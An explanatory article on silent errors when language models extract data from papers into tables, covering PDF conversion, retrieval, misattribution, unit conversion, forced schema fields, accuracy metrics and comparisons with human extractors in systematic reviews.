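# Silent errors when language models extract data for research and AI evaluation

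## What a silent extraction error is

Data extraction means turning the contents of a document, figure or text into entries in a predefined table. People did this by hand for decades, and many now have a large language model do the reading. Such a model is trained on text and can answer questions about a document. Medical researchers use these models for systematic reviews, which are planned surveys of all the studies on a question. These reviews often end in a meta-analysis, which pools the studies' results statistically. Materials scientists use the models to fill databases with property values from published papers. Social scientists use them to assign labels (categories or scores) to speeches or social media posts. AI evaluators use one model to find the final answer in another model's output, so that software can compare it with an answer key.

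Some of the entries come out wrong. A silent error is a wrong or missing entry that passes the format checks and gives the user no warning.

One example comes from IPSOS, a lung cancer trial that compared atezolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, with chemotherapy. Its published report gives survival separately for patients with different levels of PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the results in one pass. For patients with PD-L1 on 1 to 49% of their tumour cells, the median survival times in the two arms were 8.4 and 10.2 months, but the model swapped them. Both numbers are real, in the right unit and plausible for this disease, yet the table favours the wrong treatment in that subgroup. Of the 12 rows the table should have had, 8 contained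 at least one error. Ren and colleagues chose this table to argue for their own multi-step system, which extracted it correctly with the same model, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

### From document to table

Most extraction systems follow roughly the same steps. Someone collects the documents, usually as PDFs, and software converts each one to plain text or page images. A language model reads the result together with a list of fields, which are the items to extract, such as the number of patients in the control group. The model returns its entries in a structured format, commonly JSON. This output must match a schema that specifies which fields must appear and what type of value each may hold. Software, people or both then check the entries in some way before they are analyzed.

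The amount of checking varies a good deal. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for medical reviews in which the review team writes a definition and rules for every field, for instance “return the analyzed N, not the enrolled N”. The model attaches the source sentence to each value as its provenance, the record of where the value came from. Two reviewers then check the entries separately, and a third person settles their disagreements. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which collects data on a class of solar cells, relies more on software. If the model's output does not fit the data format, the program returns it to the model with the error message, up to three times. Entries that fit go on to the database.

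An error can enter at any point before the check, even before the model reads anything. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, had a small model extract the settings of computer simulations from physics papers and compared its output with an expert's reading of the PDFs. The software that converted the PDFs to text dropped six of the settings the expert found (6.7%). No model could have extracted them from that text, and nothing in the later steps showed that they were missing.

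### Loud and silent failures

Some failures are loud, meaning that software can catch them. For example, the program crashes, the output is not valid JSON, a required field is missing, a word appears where a number belongs, or a trial arm has more deaths than patients. These failures waste time, but the software can try again.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, counted both loud and silent errors for 21 models. On 5,000 text records, the small open model GPT-OSS 20B produced broken JSON 13.2% of the time, a loud failure that is easy to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of cases, but only 82.5% of its values and 48.6% of its complete records were correct. In one example from a meeting transcript, a model returned a target market of “15 to 35 years” as “25 to 35”, an error that no format check could detect.

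Those figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The scoring required exact matches, so “United States” counted as wrong where the stored answer was “American”, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. The researchers also work for a company whose own model was in the comparison, and GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's leading model by December 2026. The gap between valid and correct output is too large for these problems to explain entirely, though they may affect its exact size.

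Larger models can make fewer loud errors but more silent ones. *LLMStructBench* (2026) tested the DeepSeek-R1 family from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smallest model often dropped required fields, a loud error that disappeared at medium size. But the number of test runs with a wrong value rose from 389 to 632 at 32 billion parameters, then fell to 501, about half of all runs, at 70 billion.

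Whether an error is silent depends on the pipeline around it. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026), a model turned layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 into 0.38 and 1.3, probably by confusing nanometres with ångströms, which differ by a factor of ten. The pipeline checks each numeric field against a permitted range and sends violations back to the model. This error is silent if no range is set, but a tight enough range exposes it. Range checks can't catch the IPSOS swap, because each number would be acceptable in either place. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated review system with range and consistency checks, still lists among its known failures reading from the wrong table and confusing all patients assigned to a treatment with only those who followed the protocol.

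### Kinds of error

An omission is a field left blank although the source contains the information. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) found that omissions were the most common error, with the model answering "not specified" where the paper did specify. Omissions are easy to miss because a blank is also the right entry when a paper leaves something out. In Sharma's test, more than half of the settings the model recorded as unreported were in the paper.

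A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is an entry with no basis in the source. Sharma's model sometimes entered 3.64 ångströms, the well-known lattice constant of penta-graphene, for papers about other compounds. It had apparently memorised the figure in training.

In a misattribution error, the model records a value from the source under the wrong group, outcome, material or condition. The IPSOS swap is one example. Sercombe and colleagues report another, in which a study's baseline sample size was recorded as its follow-up sample size. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers, describes surgical techniques recorded under the wrong operation, with first operations and later revisions confused.

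Unit and notation errors keep the digits but change the quantity, as with the laser layers. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 meV recorded as 100 eV, a thousandfold difference. Recording the wrong category is the same kind of mistake in a non-numeric data field. For example, Sercombe and colleagues' model described a randomized trial as a pre-post study, which only compares people before and after treatment.

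The boundaries between these errors are not firm. Sercombe and colleagues treated that last mistake as something like a hallucination, while other researchers would call it a misreading. Counts from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, but fabrication, the best-known failure of language models, is seldom the main error in them. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 on sepsis trials and classed 91.4% of the errors as missing or incorrect data, which included values from the wrong treatment group or time point. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, which relied mostly on OpenAI's o3-mini, recorded 164 mistakes across a whole review, of which 83 were omissions and 14 were hallucinations.

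Newer models show much the same pattern. Kosuri and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and examined 1,003 disagreements with earlier human extractions, from a sample weighted towards difficult fields. About 300 were model errors. Of these, 138 were missing rows or values and 160 were values tied to the wrong arm, time point, cohort, denominator or regimen, so almost none were invented values. Small models may invent values more often. A filter in Sharma's pipeline deleted 51 numbers that did not occur in the paper, 16.4% of those it could test.

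Misattribution deserves the most suspicion because the usual checks confirm only that a number appears in the source, and a misattributed number does. Sharma's software accepted an entry only if the model's supporting quotation appeared in the paper. It still accepted a lattice constant of silicon disulfide recorded as silicon's, because the quotation was genuine. Only a person reading the paper noticed the error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows of a finished table and asked a model to check it against the sources. The model missed all 40 misplaced cells and cited page numbers in support of them.

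Models also assign variables the wrong roles. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, asked GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL to extract pairs of variables from studies of statistical associations. Of 4,430 spurious answers, 688 had the right two variables but swapped the predictor and the outcome.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

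Researchers score an extraction by comparing it with reference data, which people have usually entered by hand. Suppose a table has ten fields for one trial, and the paper reports seven of them.

| Field | In the paper | Model's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Brazil | Brazil | Correct |
| Design | Randomized trial | Randomized trial | Correct |
| Patients at start, treatment arm | 120 | 120 | Correct |
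| Patients at start, control arm | 118 | 118 | Correct |
| Patients at follow-up, treatment arm | 104 | 120 | Misattribution |
| Deaths, treatment arm | 14 | Blank | Omission |
| Deaths, control arm | 22 | Blank | Omission |
| Funding source | Not reported | Blank | Correct blank |
| Registration number | Not reported | Blank | Correct blank |
| Mean body weight | Not reported | Blank | Correct blank |

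Precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct. The model made five entries and four are right, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Recall is the share of entries in the source that the model extracted correctly. The source contains seven, so recall is 4/7, or 57%. The misplaced 120 lowers both measures because it is a wrong entry and the true value, 104, is missing from the table. Many papers combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 67% here.

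Accuracy is the share of all fields that are correct, including those correctly left blank. For the trial above, it is 7/10, or 70%. Each field that the paper doesn't report and the model leaves blank raises accuracy. Without the three correct blanks, it would be 4/7, or 57%. For some tasks, counting blanks makes no sense. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of everything clinically relevant in hospital discharge summaries, gives no credit for items correctly left out, because the number of things absent from a text is unlimited.

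Some scores don't measure whether the extracted values are correct. Sharma reports a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 67.3%, but these measure only whether the model correctly identified that a paper states a given setting. By that rule, the misplaced 120 counts as a success, and the trial's precision rises to 100%. When Sharma checked the values in one field, the name of the simulation software, the model was right in 8 out of 10 cases.

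All these measures give a wrong country and a wrong death count the same weight. Oami and colleagues therefore also graded errors by severity. They called an outcome error major if it could change the result of a review, such as a wrong number of patients or deaths.

### From fields to records

A low error rate per field can still leave errors in a large share of records. Suppose a review extracts 25 fields from each of 40 trials, and 2.5% of the 1,000 entries, or about 25, contain a serious error. If errors occur independently, the chance that a record with *k* fields has none is (1 − *e*)^*k*, where *e* is the error rate per field. Here that is 0.975^25, or about 53%, so roughly 19 of the 40 records would contain at least one serious error.

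Real errors cluster in difficult papers rather than occurring independently. Kosuri and colleagues found them concentrated in reports with many arms and tables. In Tan and D'Souza's most demanding task, average recall fell from 0.45 for papers with up to five results to 0.32 for papers with more than thirty. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 88.5% across studies.

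When errors cluster by paper, more records are clean than the simple formula predicts. Suppose ten complicated trials have an error rate of 8% and the other thirty a rate of about 0.7%. The review still has about 25 errors, but about 27 of the 40 records have none, instead of the 21 that the formula predicts. But nearly all of the complicated trials contain at least one error, and often several.

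Errors also cluster in difficult fields, which spreads them across more records. In the health economics study, 8.9% of entries for patient characteristics were incorrect, compared with 25.4% for costs. In the metabolic phenotyping review, accuracy was 100% for some fields but 57.6% for the time since infection. If all 25 errors in the imaginary review were in a single field, they would affect 25 different trials and leave only 15 records without errors. A meta-analysis of that field would pool 40 numbers, including the 25 wrong ones.

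## How wrong values arise between the document and the database

The band gap of a material, usually given in electronvolts (eV), is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. One of the papers that Ning and colleagues used to test extraction tools contains the words “ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)”, a value for zinc oxide. Before it reaches a database, the value goes through PDF conversion, often passage selection, extraction by the language model, and sometimes unit conversion. Any of these steps can corrupt it without triggering an error.

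### Converting the PDF

A PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page. It often doesn't record which characters form a sentence, a table row or an exponent, so conversion software has to infer this from the layout. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) explains that formulas are especially difficult because a character's position affects its meaning. A raised digit is a power and a lowered one is usually a label. If the software puts everything on one line, 10⁻⁸ can become 10-8.

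*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which sorts errors in scientific databases by the step that causes them, also lists lost decimal points, lost minus signs and two-column pages that software reads straight across. Without its decimal point, the zinc oxide value becomes 34 eV. A model that copies the converted text perfectly returns a wrong number. Its supporting quotation matches that text exactly, so only a comparison with the original page would expose the error.

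Parsers often copy the digits in a table correctly but lose or mismatch their labels. *ParseBench-2* (2026) describes a parser that misses one row boundary, which shifts the values by a row and gives every number the wrong label. Parsers can also drop the column headers or the units, or merge two rows so that one cell reads “9,412 7,208”. A check for valid numbers would probably catch the merged cell, but it would accept the shifted rows.

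Some information never reaches the model. Sharma's conversion software lost six settings from the physics papers. The pipeline also didn't download supplementary files, so it recorded any setting that appeared only in a supplement as unreported. By its count, 10 of 17 preprints stated every required setting, compared with 9 of 40 journal articles. Journals often move such details into supplements, so this gap may not mean that preprint authors are more careful.

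Researchers can't always inspect the text converted from a PDF. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) uploaded 536 PDFs to OpenAI's API, which converts files internally before passing them to GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. They warn that this step may mishandle columns, tables and footnotes, so some apparent model errors may be conversion errors.

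### Finding the right passage

Many systems give the model only part of each document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the text into chunks and scores each one for similarity to a query, such as a request for band gaps. The model receives only the highest-scoring chunks, so it won't receive the chunk with the answer if that chunk ranks too low.

Ning and colleagues saw this happen with the zinc oxide value. They started with ten sentences around it and added five on each side at a time until they had the whole article, producing 37 versions. They ran six variants of a retrieval tool on each. As the text grew, the value could drop out of the selected chunks and later return, because the added sentences moved the chunk boundaries and changed the similarity scores. Irrelevant passages sometimes outranked the right one. Whether 3.4 eV reached the model therefore depended partly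 on unrelated text.

The same sensitivity may explain another of their results. They had two PDFs of each of their 200 papers, a preprint and the publisher's version, and expected the tools to perform about equally well on both. One tool had an F1 score of 27% on the publisher's versions and 18% on the preprints, while another had 20% on the publisher's versions and 26% on the preprints. The converted texts of the two versions differed mostly in small details, which fits this explanation, but the margins of error were wide.

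Retrieval can also separate a number from the words that explain it. In the papers Sharma used, "40 Ry" (rydbergs, a unit of energy) can refer to different settings depending on the simulation software, which the authors may name pages away. A keyword search found only 58.2% of the context needed to interpret the settings, and 71.1% when Sharma doubled the text around each match. Sharma therefore gave the model whole papers.

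Whole papers can be too long for a small system. For 9 of 69 papers, the program running Sharma's model silently deleted the beginning of the prompt to make the rest fit. Larger models have less trouble. GPT-4.1 accepts about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Cinar and colleagues did not have to shorten any of their 536 papers.

### Attaching the number to the right material

Once the model has the text, it must choose the right number and connect it to the right material. Ning and colleagues tested twelve variants of five tools on their 200 papers. People had found 220 band gaps in 37 of the papers and none in the other 163. The researchers sorted the tools' wrong records into seven classes, assigning up to two classes to each record.

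| Error class | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong value: the number is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| Wrong material: the paper mentions the material but gives no band gap for it | 394 |
| Incomplete material: the record lacks a detail needed to identify the material | 294 |
| Hallucination: the material or value is not in the paper | 265 |
| Inaccurate value: for example, “~1.45 eV” without the “~” | 114 |
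| Wrong unit: for example, eV instead of meV | 40 |
| Wrong pairing: two or more materials have each other's values | 14 |

The two largest classes of error are real numbers and real materials recorded in the wrong role. Incomplete descriptions of materials are harder to notice. One paper gives a gap of about 0.7 eV for samarium nitride in a particular magnetic phase, but names the phase and the number in separate sentences. A record that lists only "samarium nitride" looks complete, yet it applies the value to every phase of the compound.

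These counts are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how common errors are now. Three of the twelve variants used Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, and by the study's figures they produced 712 of the 1,126 wrong records. The scoring was also strict, as the missing “~” shows. Still, the tools without Llama 2 did poorly too. The best one, which used Qwen2.5 14B, found 20% of the band gaps, and 43% of its records were correct. Even when a single sentence gave one material and one value, no tool found more than a quarter of these band gaps.

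Models are more likely to link a value to the wrong item when a paper discusses several similar ones. Li, Sadekar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on papers about how viruses survive or how water treatment removes them. Besides misreading charts, the models could attach one virus's experimental conditions to another when a passage discussed both. One paper described, in a single sentence, keeping virus samples for three hours in laboratory media and two hours in mucus. A model could easily record three hours for the mucus results.

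The same problem affects papers on solar cells, which often compare several devices and report their voltages and efficiencies in different paragraphs and tables. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* warns that both people and software can combine values from different devices in one record. Every number in such a record is genuine, but the combination doesn't match any device that was built.

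Sometimes the model mistakes one kind of quantity for another. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* gives an example in which an electric field strength of “5 kV/cm” became a temperature of 5 K.

### Filling required fields

Some systems enforce the schema through constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would violate the schema as the model writes. This ensures that a numeric field contains a number, but not that the number is correct. If the schema doesn't allow a blank, the model has to write something even when the source contains no answer.

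*PhantomFill* (2026) tested this effect by giving models inputs that contained no answer and changing only the output format. The formats were ordinary prose, a schema with an option for missing evidence, and a schema with required fields and no such option. With the last format, all nine open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented an answer every time. A prompt instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested with it. The most dangerous field was a fixed list of choices without "unknown". The 100% figure partly follows from the test's design, because such a field leaves no valid way to give an honest answer. The inputs were not scientific papers, but someone designing an extraction table can easily create the same problem.

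Some prompts tell models to enter a filler value when they can't find the information. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, did this for required fields. Unless the schema supplied a default, models were to enter “#” in text fields and the first option in fields with a fixed list. A “#” is easy to find later, but if a list of study designs began with “randomized trial”, every study with an unclear design would be recorded as a randomized trial.

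Requiring a minimum number of items can have a similar effect. *Padding to k* (2026) tested open-weight models by asking them to list the requests in an email, sometimes with a minimum of three or five. One email contained a single request, but Qwen3.5 9B also listed a sentence saying that the accountants knew the figure would be a guess. Most of the extra entries across the test were real text from the documents, so a program that checks quotations would accept them.

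Sending an answer back to the model for correction, as the perovskite pipeline does, can also introduce wrong values, because the error message explains only what is wrong with the format. A plausible number of the right type will pass the next check even if it is incorrect. The pipeline later deletes numbers it can't find in the PDF, which removes many invented values but not real numbers in the wrong field.

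Cinar and colleagues used a safer kind of repair. Their program fixed only brackets, quotation marks and commas, and if that failed, they had a smaller model correct only the formatting. After these repairs, the output was valid for all 536 papers. But average agreement with the human entries was only 78% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5, though errors in the human data may explain some of the disagreements.

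Constrained decoding can also make a model less accurate. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions with the providers' structured-output modes and found that accuracy could fall even when the output was valid. The researchers suggest that a model working from an ordinary prompt can skip a difficult part or leave it blank and still get the rest right, while constrained decoding makes it complete the whole structure.

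### Silent failures in a small local model

Sharma's audit of density-functional-theory papers, which describe computer simulations of materials, shows how several of these problems combine. It used Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. An expert made 201 judgements across 25 papers about whether each paper stated a given setting. The model's recall was 67.3% across nine fields, or 69.8% excluding a field that applies to only some software and that the model never found.

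Sharma identified five kinds of silent failure in the system, including the deleted beginnings of prompts. In another, the model filled unstated fields with default numbers such as 0.0 or 1.0. It also replaced missing values with memorised constants, or with smooth series that looked like real measurements, such as evenly spaced energies from −7.1 to −7.7 eV. In 30 cases (5.7%), the model marked a setting as reported but cited as evidence a statement that the authors had not reported it.

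The fifth failure produced empty records. Sharma ran the model three times on each of 69 papers, and for 21 of them at least one run returned no settings. The laptop's graphics card was too small for the whole model, so part of it ran elsewhere, which slightly changed the calculations. A single "true" that became "false" could lead the model to leave every field empty, and the result was still valid JSON. Combining the three runs recovered settings for 4 of the 21 papers. The other 17 stayed empty, and Sharma could not tell which papers had reported no settings.

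Recall rose from 67.3% to 78.8% when the same model ran at the same numerical precision on a graphics card that could hold the entire model. The hardware can therefore change the data without causing an error message, although these rates don't carry over to much larger models.

### Converting units

Suppose the database stores band gaps in millielectronvolts (meV), so zinc oxide's 3.4 eV should be entered as 3,400. If the model converts the value and a program then converts it again, the entry becomes 3,400,000. If each step leaves the conversion to the other, the entry stays at 3.4. Either way, it is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

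Models also make such mistakes on their own. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) gave models short problems that required unit conversion. A Mistral model got 301 of them wrong, even after the researchers allowed for differences in answer format. Of these errors, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The model may have copied the number for a smaller unit into an answer in a larger one, as if 340 centimetres were 340 metres. The problems covered only four types of conversion, so the error rate may not apply more widely.

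Errors can be much larger when papers report different mathematical forms of the same quantity. AxionLimits is a public collection of more than 600 experimental limits on the coupling, *g*, which measures how strongly possible dark matter particles interact with ordinary matter. Some papers plot *g*, while others plot *g*², a decay rate or a particle lifetime. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) presents a system that reads these papers and proposes new entries.

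One paper plotted the square of a coupling *g*, so extracting *g* required taking a square root. In an early version of the system, either the model or the conversion program could do this. If *g* is 10⁻⁸, the plot shows 10⁻¹⁶. Skipping the square root makes the database entry eight orders of magnitude too small, and taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, which is four orders of magnitude too large. Yuan and Ramanathan report that skipped and repeated conversions turned correct readings into errors of about eight orders of magnitude.

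They then limited the model to reading the plot and left the arithmetic to code. The model must return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity on the axis. The code converts the values once, using formulas the researchers have checked, and sends unfamiliar quantities to a person. After this change, the extracted curve for the same paper typically differed from the repository's by about 10%. The model sometimes converted values anyway and still labelled them as squared, so the code also checks whether their size fits the label.

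In the system's newer default method, an AI agent reads the paper, chooses the formula and can write and run its own code to apply it. With Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's curves met the accuracy standard, compared with 20.9% for the fixed pipeline. To pass, a curve had to cover nearly the same range of particle masses as the repository's version, and at least 90% of the compared values had to agree within a factor of two. In one case, the pipeline stated the correct equation but never applied it, while the agent applied it. The two methods also read figures differently, so the comparison doesn't test the conversion rule alone. Both methods can do the arithmetic in code, but the agent can still choose the wrong formula.

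### Leaving a field blank or guessing

A model abstains when it leaves a field blank instead of guessing. *BatteryLake* (2026) describes a system for collecting data on battery ageing. If no source states a value, the system counts a blank as correct and any entry as a hallucination. It aims to fill as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among the filled ones below a limit. These goals conflict because a model that answers only when the evidence is clear will make fewer wrong entries but omit more values.

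A model may leave a field blank even when the document contains the value. *VAREX* (2026) found that some small models understood the task but left most fields empty. In a model with 800 million parameters, accuracy was 2.1 times as high for the first quarter of the fields as for the last quarter, compared with 1.4 times at two billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the models understood the documents but struggled to write long answers. Every paper in Sharma's hand-checked sample named its simulation software, but the model recorded the name as missing in about one paper in seven.

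Required fields can also cause either omissions or fabrications, depending on whether the schema accepts empty values. When Sharma made every field required but allowed empty values, the model returned an empty value for every setting. The models in the *PhantomFill* test could not leave a field empty, and they invented answers.

The same model may guess in one case and abstain in another. In *PhantomFill*, Claude Sonnet invented a crowd in 90% of trials but never invented a customer.

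## How accurately models extract data for systematic reviews

People also misread papers and overlook values, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies of human extraction errors in reviews of medical treatments. In one, the median error rate was 24 to 26%, with wrong values at 14 to 16% and omissions at 10 to 12%. Experienced reviewers made about as many errors as beginners, though they worked faster. Mathes and colleagues also give a rate of "up to 50%", which is the share of reviews with at least one error, not the share of items that were wrong.

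The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013) compared three reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight studies. Taking their own review as correct, they found error rates of 8 to 42% in the other two. The highest rates were for choices on which careful people can disagree, such as which outcome measure or time point to record. Rates for plain inaccuracies ranged from 8 to 17%.

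People do much better on simple fields. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues had two researchers separately record mostly yes-or-no facts, such as whether a paper includes a conflict-of-interest statement. The two researchers disagreed on 6 of 416 entries, or 1.4%. Human error rates run from about 1% to over 40%, so comparing a model with people is fair only if both extract the same fields under the same rules.

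### A trial of AI-assisted extraction

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, people extracted the data without AI. In the other, a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data first and a person checked it. The trial covered 63 studies and 9,341 data elements. The adjudicators did not know which method had produced the results.

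| Measure | Claude plus a human checker | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entries | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Most of the errors in both processes were minor, and omissions were the most common type. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. It also had fewer errors overall, about 90 per 1,000 entries instead of 110. But major errors fell only from 27 to 25 per 1,000, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't show that AI assistance reduces major errors.

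Even the overall difference is less certain than it looks. The published intervals for the error rate are 8.4 to 9.6% with AI and 10.4 to 11.7% without, about as narrow as if all 9,341 entries were independent. But errors tend to cluster in difficult papers, and with only 63 studies, a few hard ones could shift either rate by more than the intervals allow for.

Grading the entries also took judgement. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of the entries, more than the sum of their error rates (20.0%). Some disagreements were presumably between two acceptable answers that differed in detail.

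The precision figures are also easy to misinterpret. Even with a precision of 99.2%, more than 1 in 100 of the filled-in entries may have been wrong. The published figures imply that about nine in ten errors counted against recall and not against precision. This could happen if the researchers treated a wrong value as a failure to find the right one. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses this rule. Under it, precision falls only when the extractor enters something for an item that the paper doesn't report.

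The most important limitation is that a person checked Claude's work, so the 9.0% depends on both the model's accuracy and how carefully the person checked. Measuring the model's accuracy alone would require a test without the checker.

### Models without a human checker

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of AI in systematic reviews. Five of them tested data extraction, and the share of wrong or missing entries ranged from 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%. That median is based on only eight results, all from GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 2, which newer models had long replaced by December 2026. The review also rated most of the 19 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. In many, the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the evaluation.

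The range probably reflects differences between the tests as much as between the models. The 31% came from GPT-4 on ten papers, where Claude 2 made errors in 4% of entries. According to the Sonnet 4.6 protocol, the gap came mainly from GPT-4's difficulty with PDFs. An earlier test of Claude 2 on ten papers, also led by Gartlehner, found a 4% error rate too. The later trial used newer versions of Claude and added a human checker, yet 9.0% of its entries were wrong. Claude is unlikely to have become worse, so the earlier test was probably easier or scored more leniently.

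A larger test shows what models tend to miss. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 in April 2025 on the full text of 58 randomized trials on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The trials came from six published meta-analyses, and the reference data contained only the items those analyses had used. The models first received a generic prompt for any medical topic, then a prompt tailored to each meta-analysis that named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and spine.

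The models' precision was between 75% and 95% with both kinds of prompt. Their recall varied much more:

| Type of data | Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | Generic | 21% | 45% | 39% |
| Statistical results | Tailored | 38% | 76% | 70% |
| Risk of bias | Generic | 73% | 70% | 76% |
| Risk of bias | Tailored | 73% | 73% | 78% |
| Study information | Generic | 52% | 63% | 75% |
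| Study information | Tailored | 76% | 81% | 84% |

"Risk of bias" here means features of a trial's design that affect how much readers can trust its results, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Study information includes the authors, the patients' characteristics and the rules for who could take part.

Across all models and prompts, 87.8% of the errors were missing fields and 10.3% were wrong values. Some of the wrong values were misattributed, as when a model gave the share of men among all patients (10%) instead of the share in the treatment group (5%). Gemini scored the entries, although it was also one of the models tested. It wasn't shown which model had produced each entry, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample of 900.

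The generic prompt partly explains the very low recall. A trial may report dozens of outcomes, and the prompt didn't specify which ones the meta-analysis needed. When a prompt named them, Gemini's recall for statistical results rose from 45% to 76% on the same papers, but the model still missed or got wrong about a quarter of the numbers.

Asking the models to review and correct their own answers helped much less. In Li and colleagues' study, it raised recall by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for the tailored prompts. Oami and colleagues tried a similar instruction on sepsis trials, as well as the phrase "Let's think step by step", and mostly saw small changes. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose share of correct outcome entries rose from 28% to 63% with the instruction to review its answers, although the uncertainty around both figures was large.

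Newer models do better, at least on a small sample. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields, 48 from each of eight papers about repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents. By the study's counts, GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 328 fields (85.4%) and Gemini in 326 (84.9%). GPT-5.2 was completely wrong in 25 fields and Gemini in 21, and the rest of their answers were partly correct.

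Many of the partly correct answers gave a mean or median but left out a standard deviation or range. Vivekanantha and colleagues regard these as minor omissions that a person can easily fill in. But a meta-analysis usually needs a standard deviation to weight a study's mean, so leaving it out can keep the study out of the analysis. The grading was strict in other ways, since an answer with the right number of patients but no percentage counted as only partly correct.

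At least one of the two models was fully correct in 339 fields, or 88.3%. The abstract gives 365 fields, or 95.1%, but the paper's breakdowns by study and by type of field both add up to 339. Neither model was fully correct in the other 45 fields, so choosing the better of the two answers would not have given a fully correct entry.

These results don't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than the people in the Gartlehner trial, who got 89% of entries right, because the papers, fields and grading rules were all different. Two medical students and a resident produced the reference data, and the resident also graded the models' answers, knowing which model had written each one. Newer models had replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by December 2026.

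### Easy and hard fields

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which fields a model is asked to extract. One trial of OpenAI's o3 model reported 100% accuracy in data extraction. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, pointed out that the model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It filled in seven fields, including the time, the place and a short summary, all of which a person could easily fill in from the abstract. None of the fields was for a treatment effect or a number of patients.

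The best evidence on how much the field matters comes from psychology. In *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025) had eight language models extract 186 variables from 2,179 studies already covered by 22 published reviews. They compared 312,329 model entries with the human ones, using several measures of accuracy.

| Accuracy by the researchers' standards | Share of variables |
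|---|---|
| Unacceptable on every measure | 20% |
| Acceptable on some measures only | 46% |
| Acceptable on every measure | 15% |
| High on every measure | 8% |
| Excellent | 12% |

Accuracy varied most between variables, less between reviews and least between models, though larger models did better. The models were more accurate on a study's context, and on features that might explain why results differ between studies, than on the numbers used to calculate the effect sizes that a meta-analysis pools.

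All eight models together took less than an hour to do a job that would take one person an estimated 6,500 hours, according to Macnamara's commentary on this work, *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*. But they were consistently less accurate than the human coders, assuming the human entries were correct.

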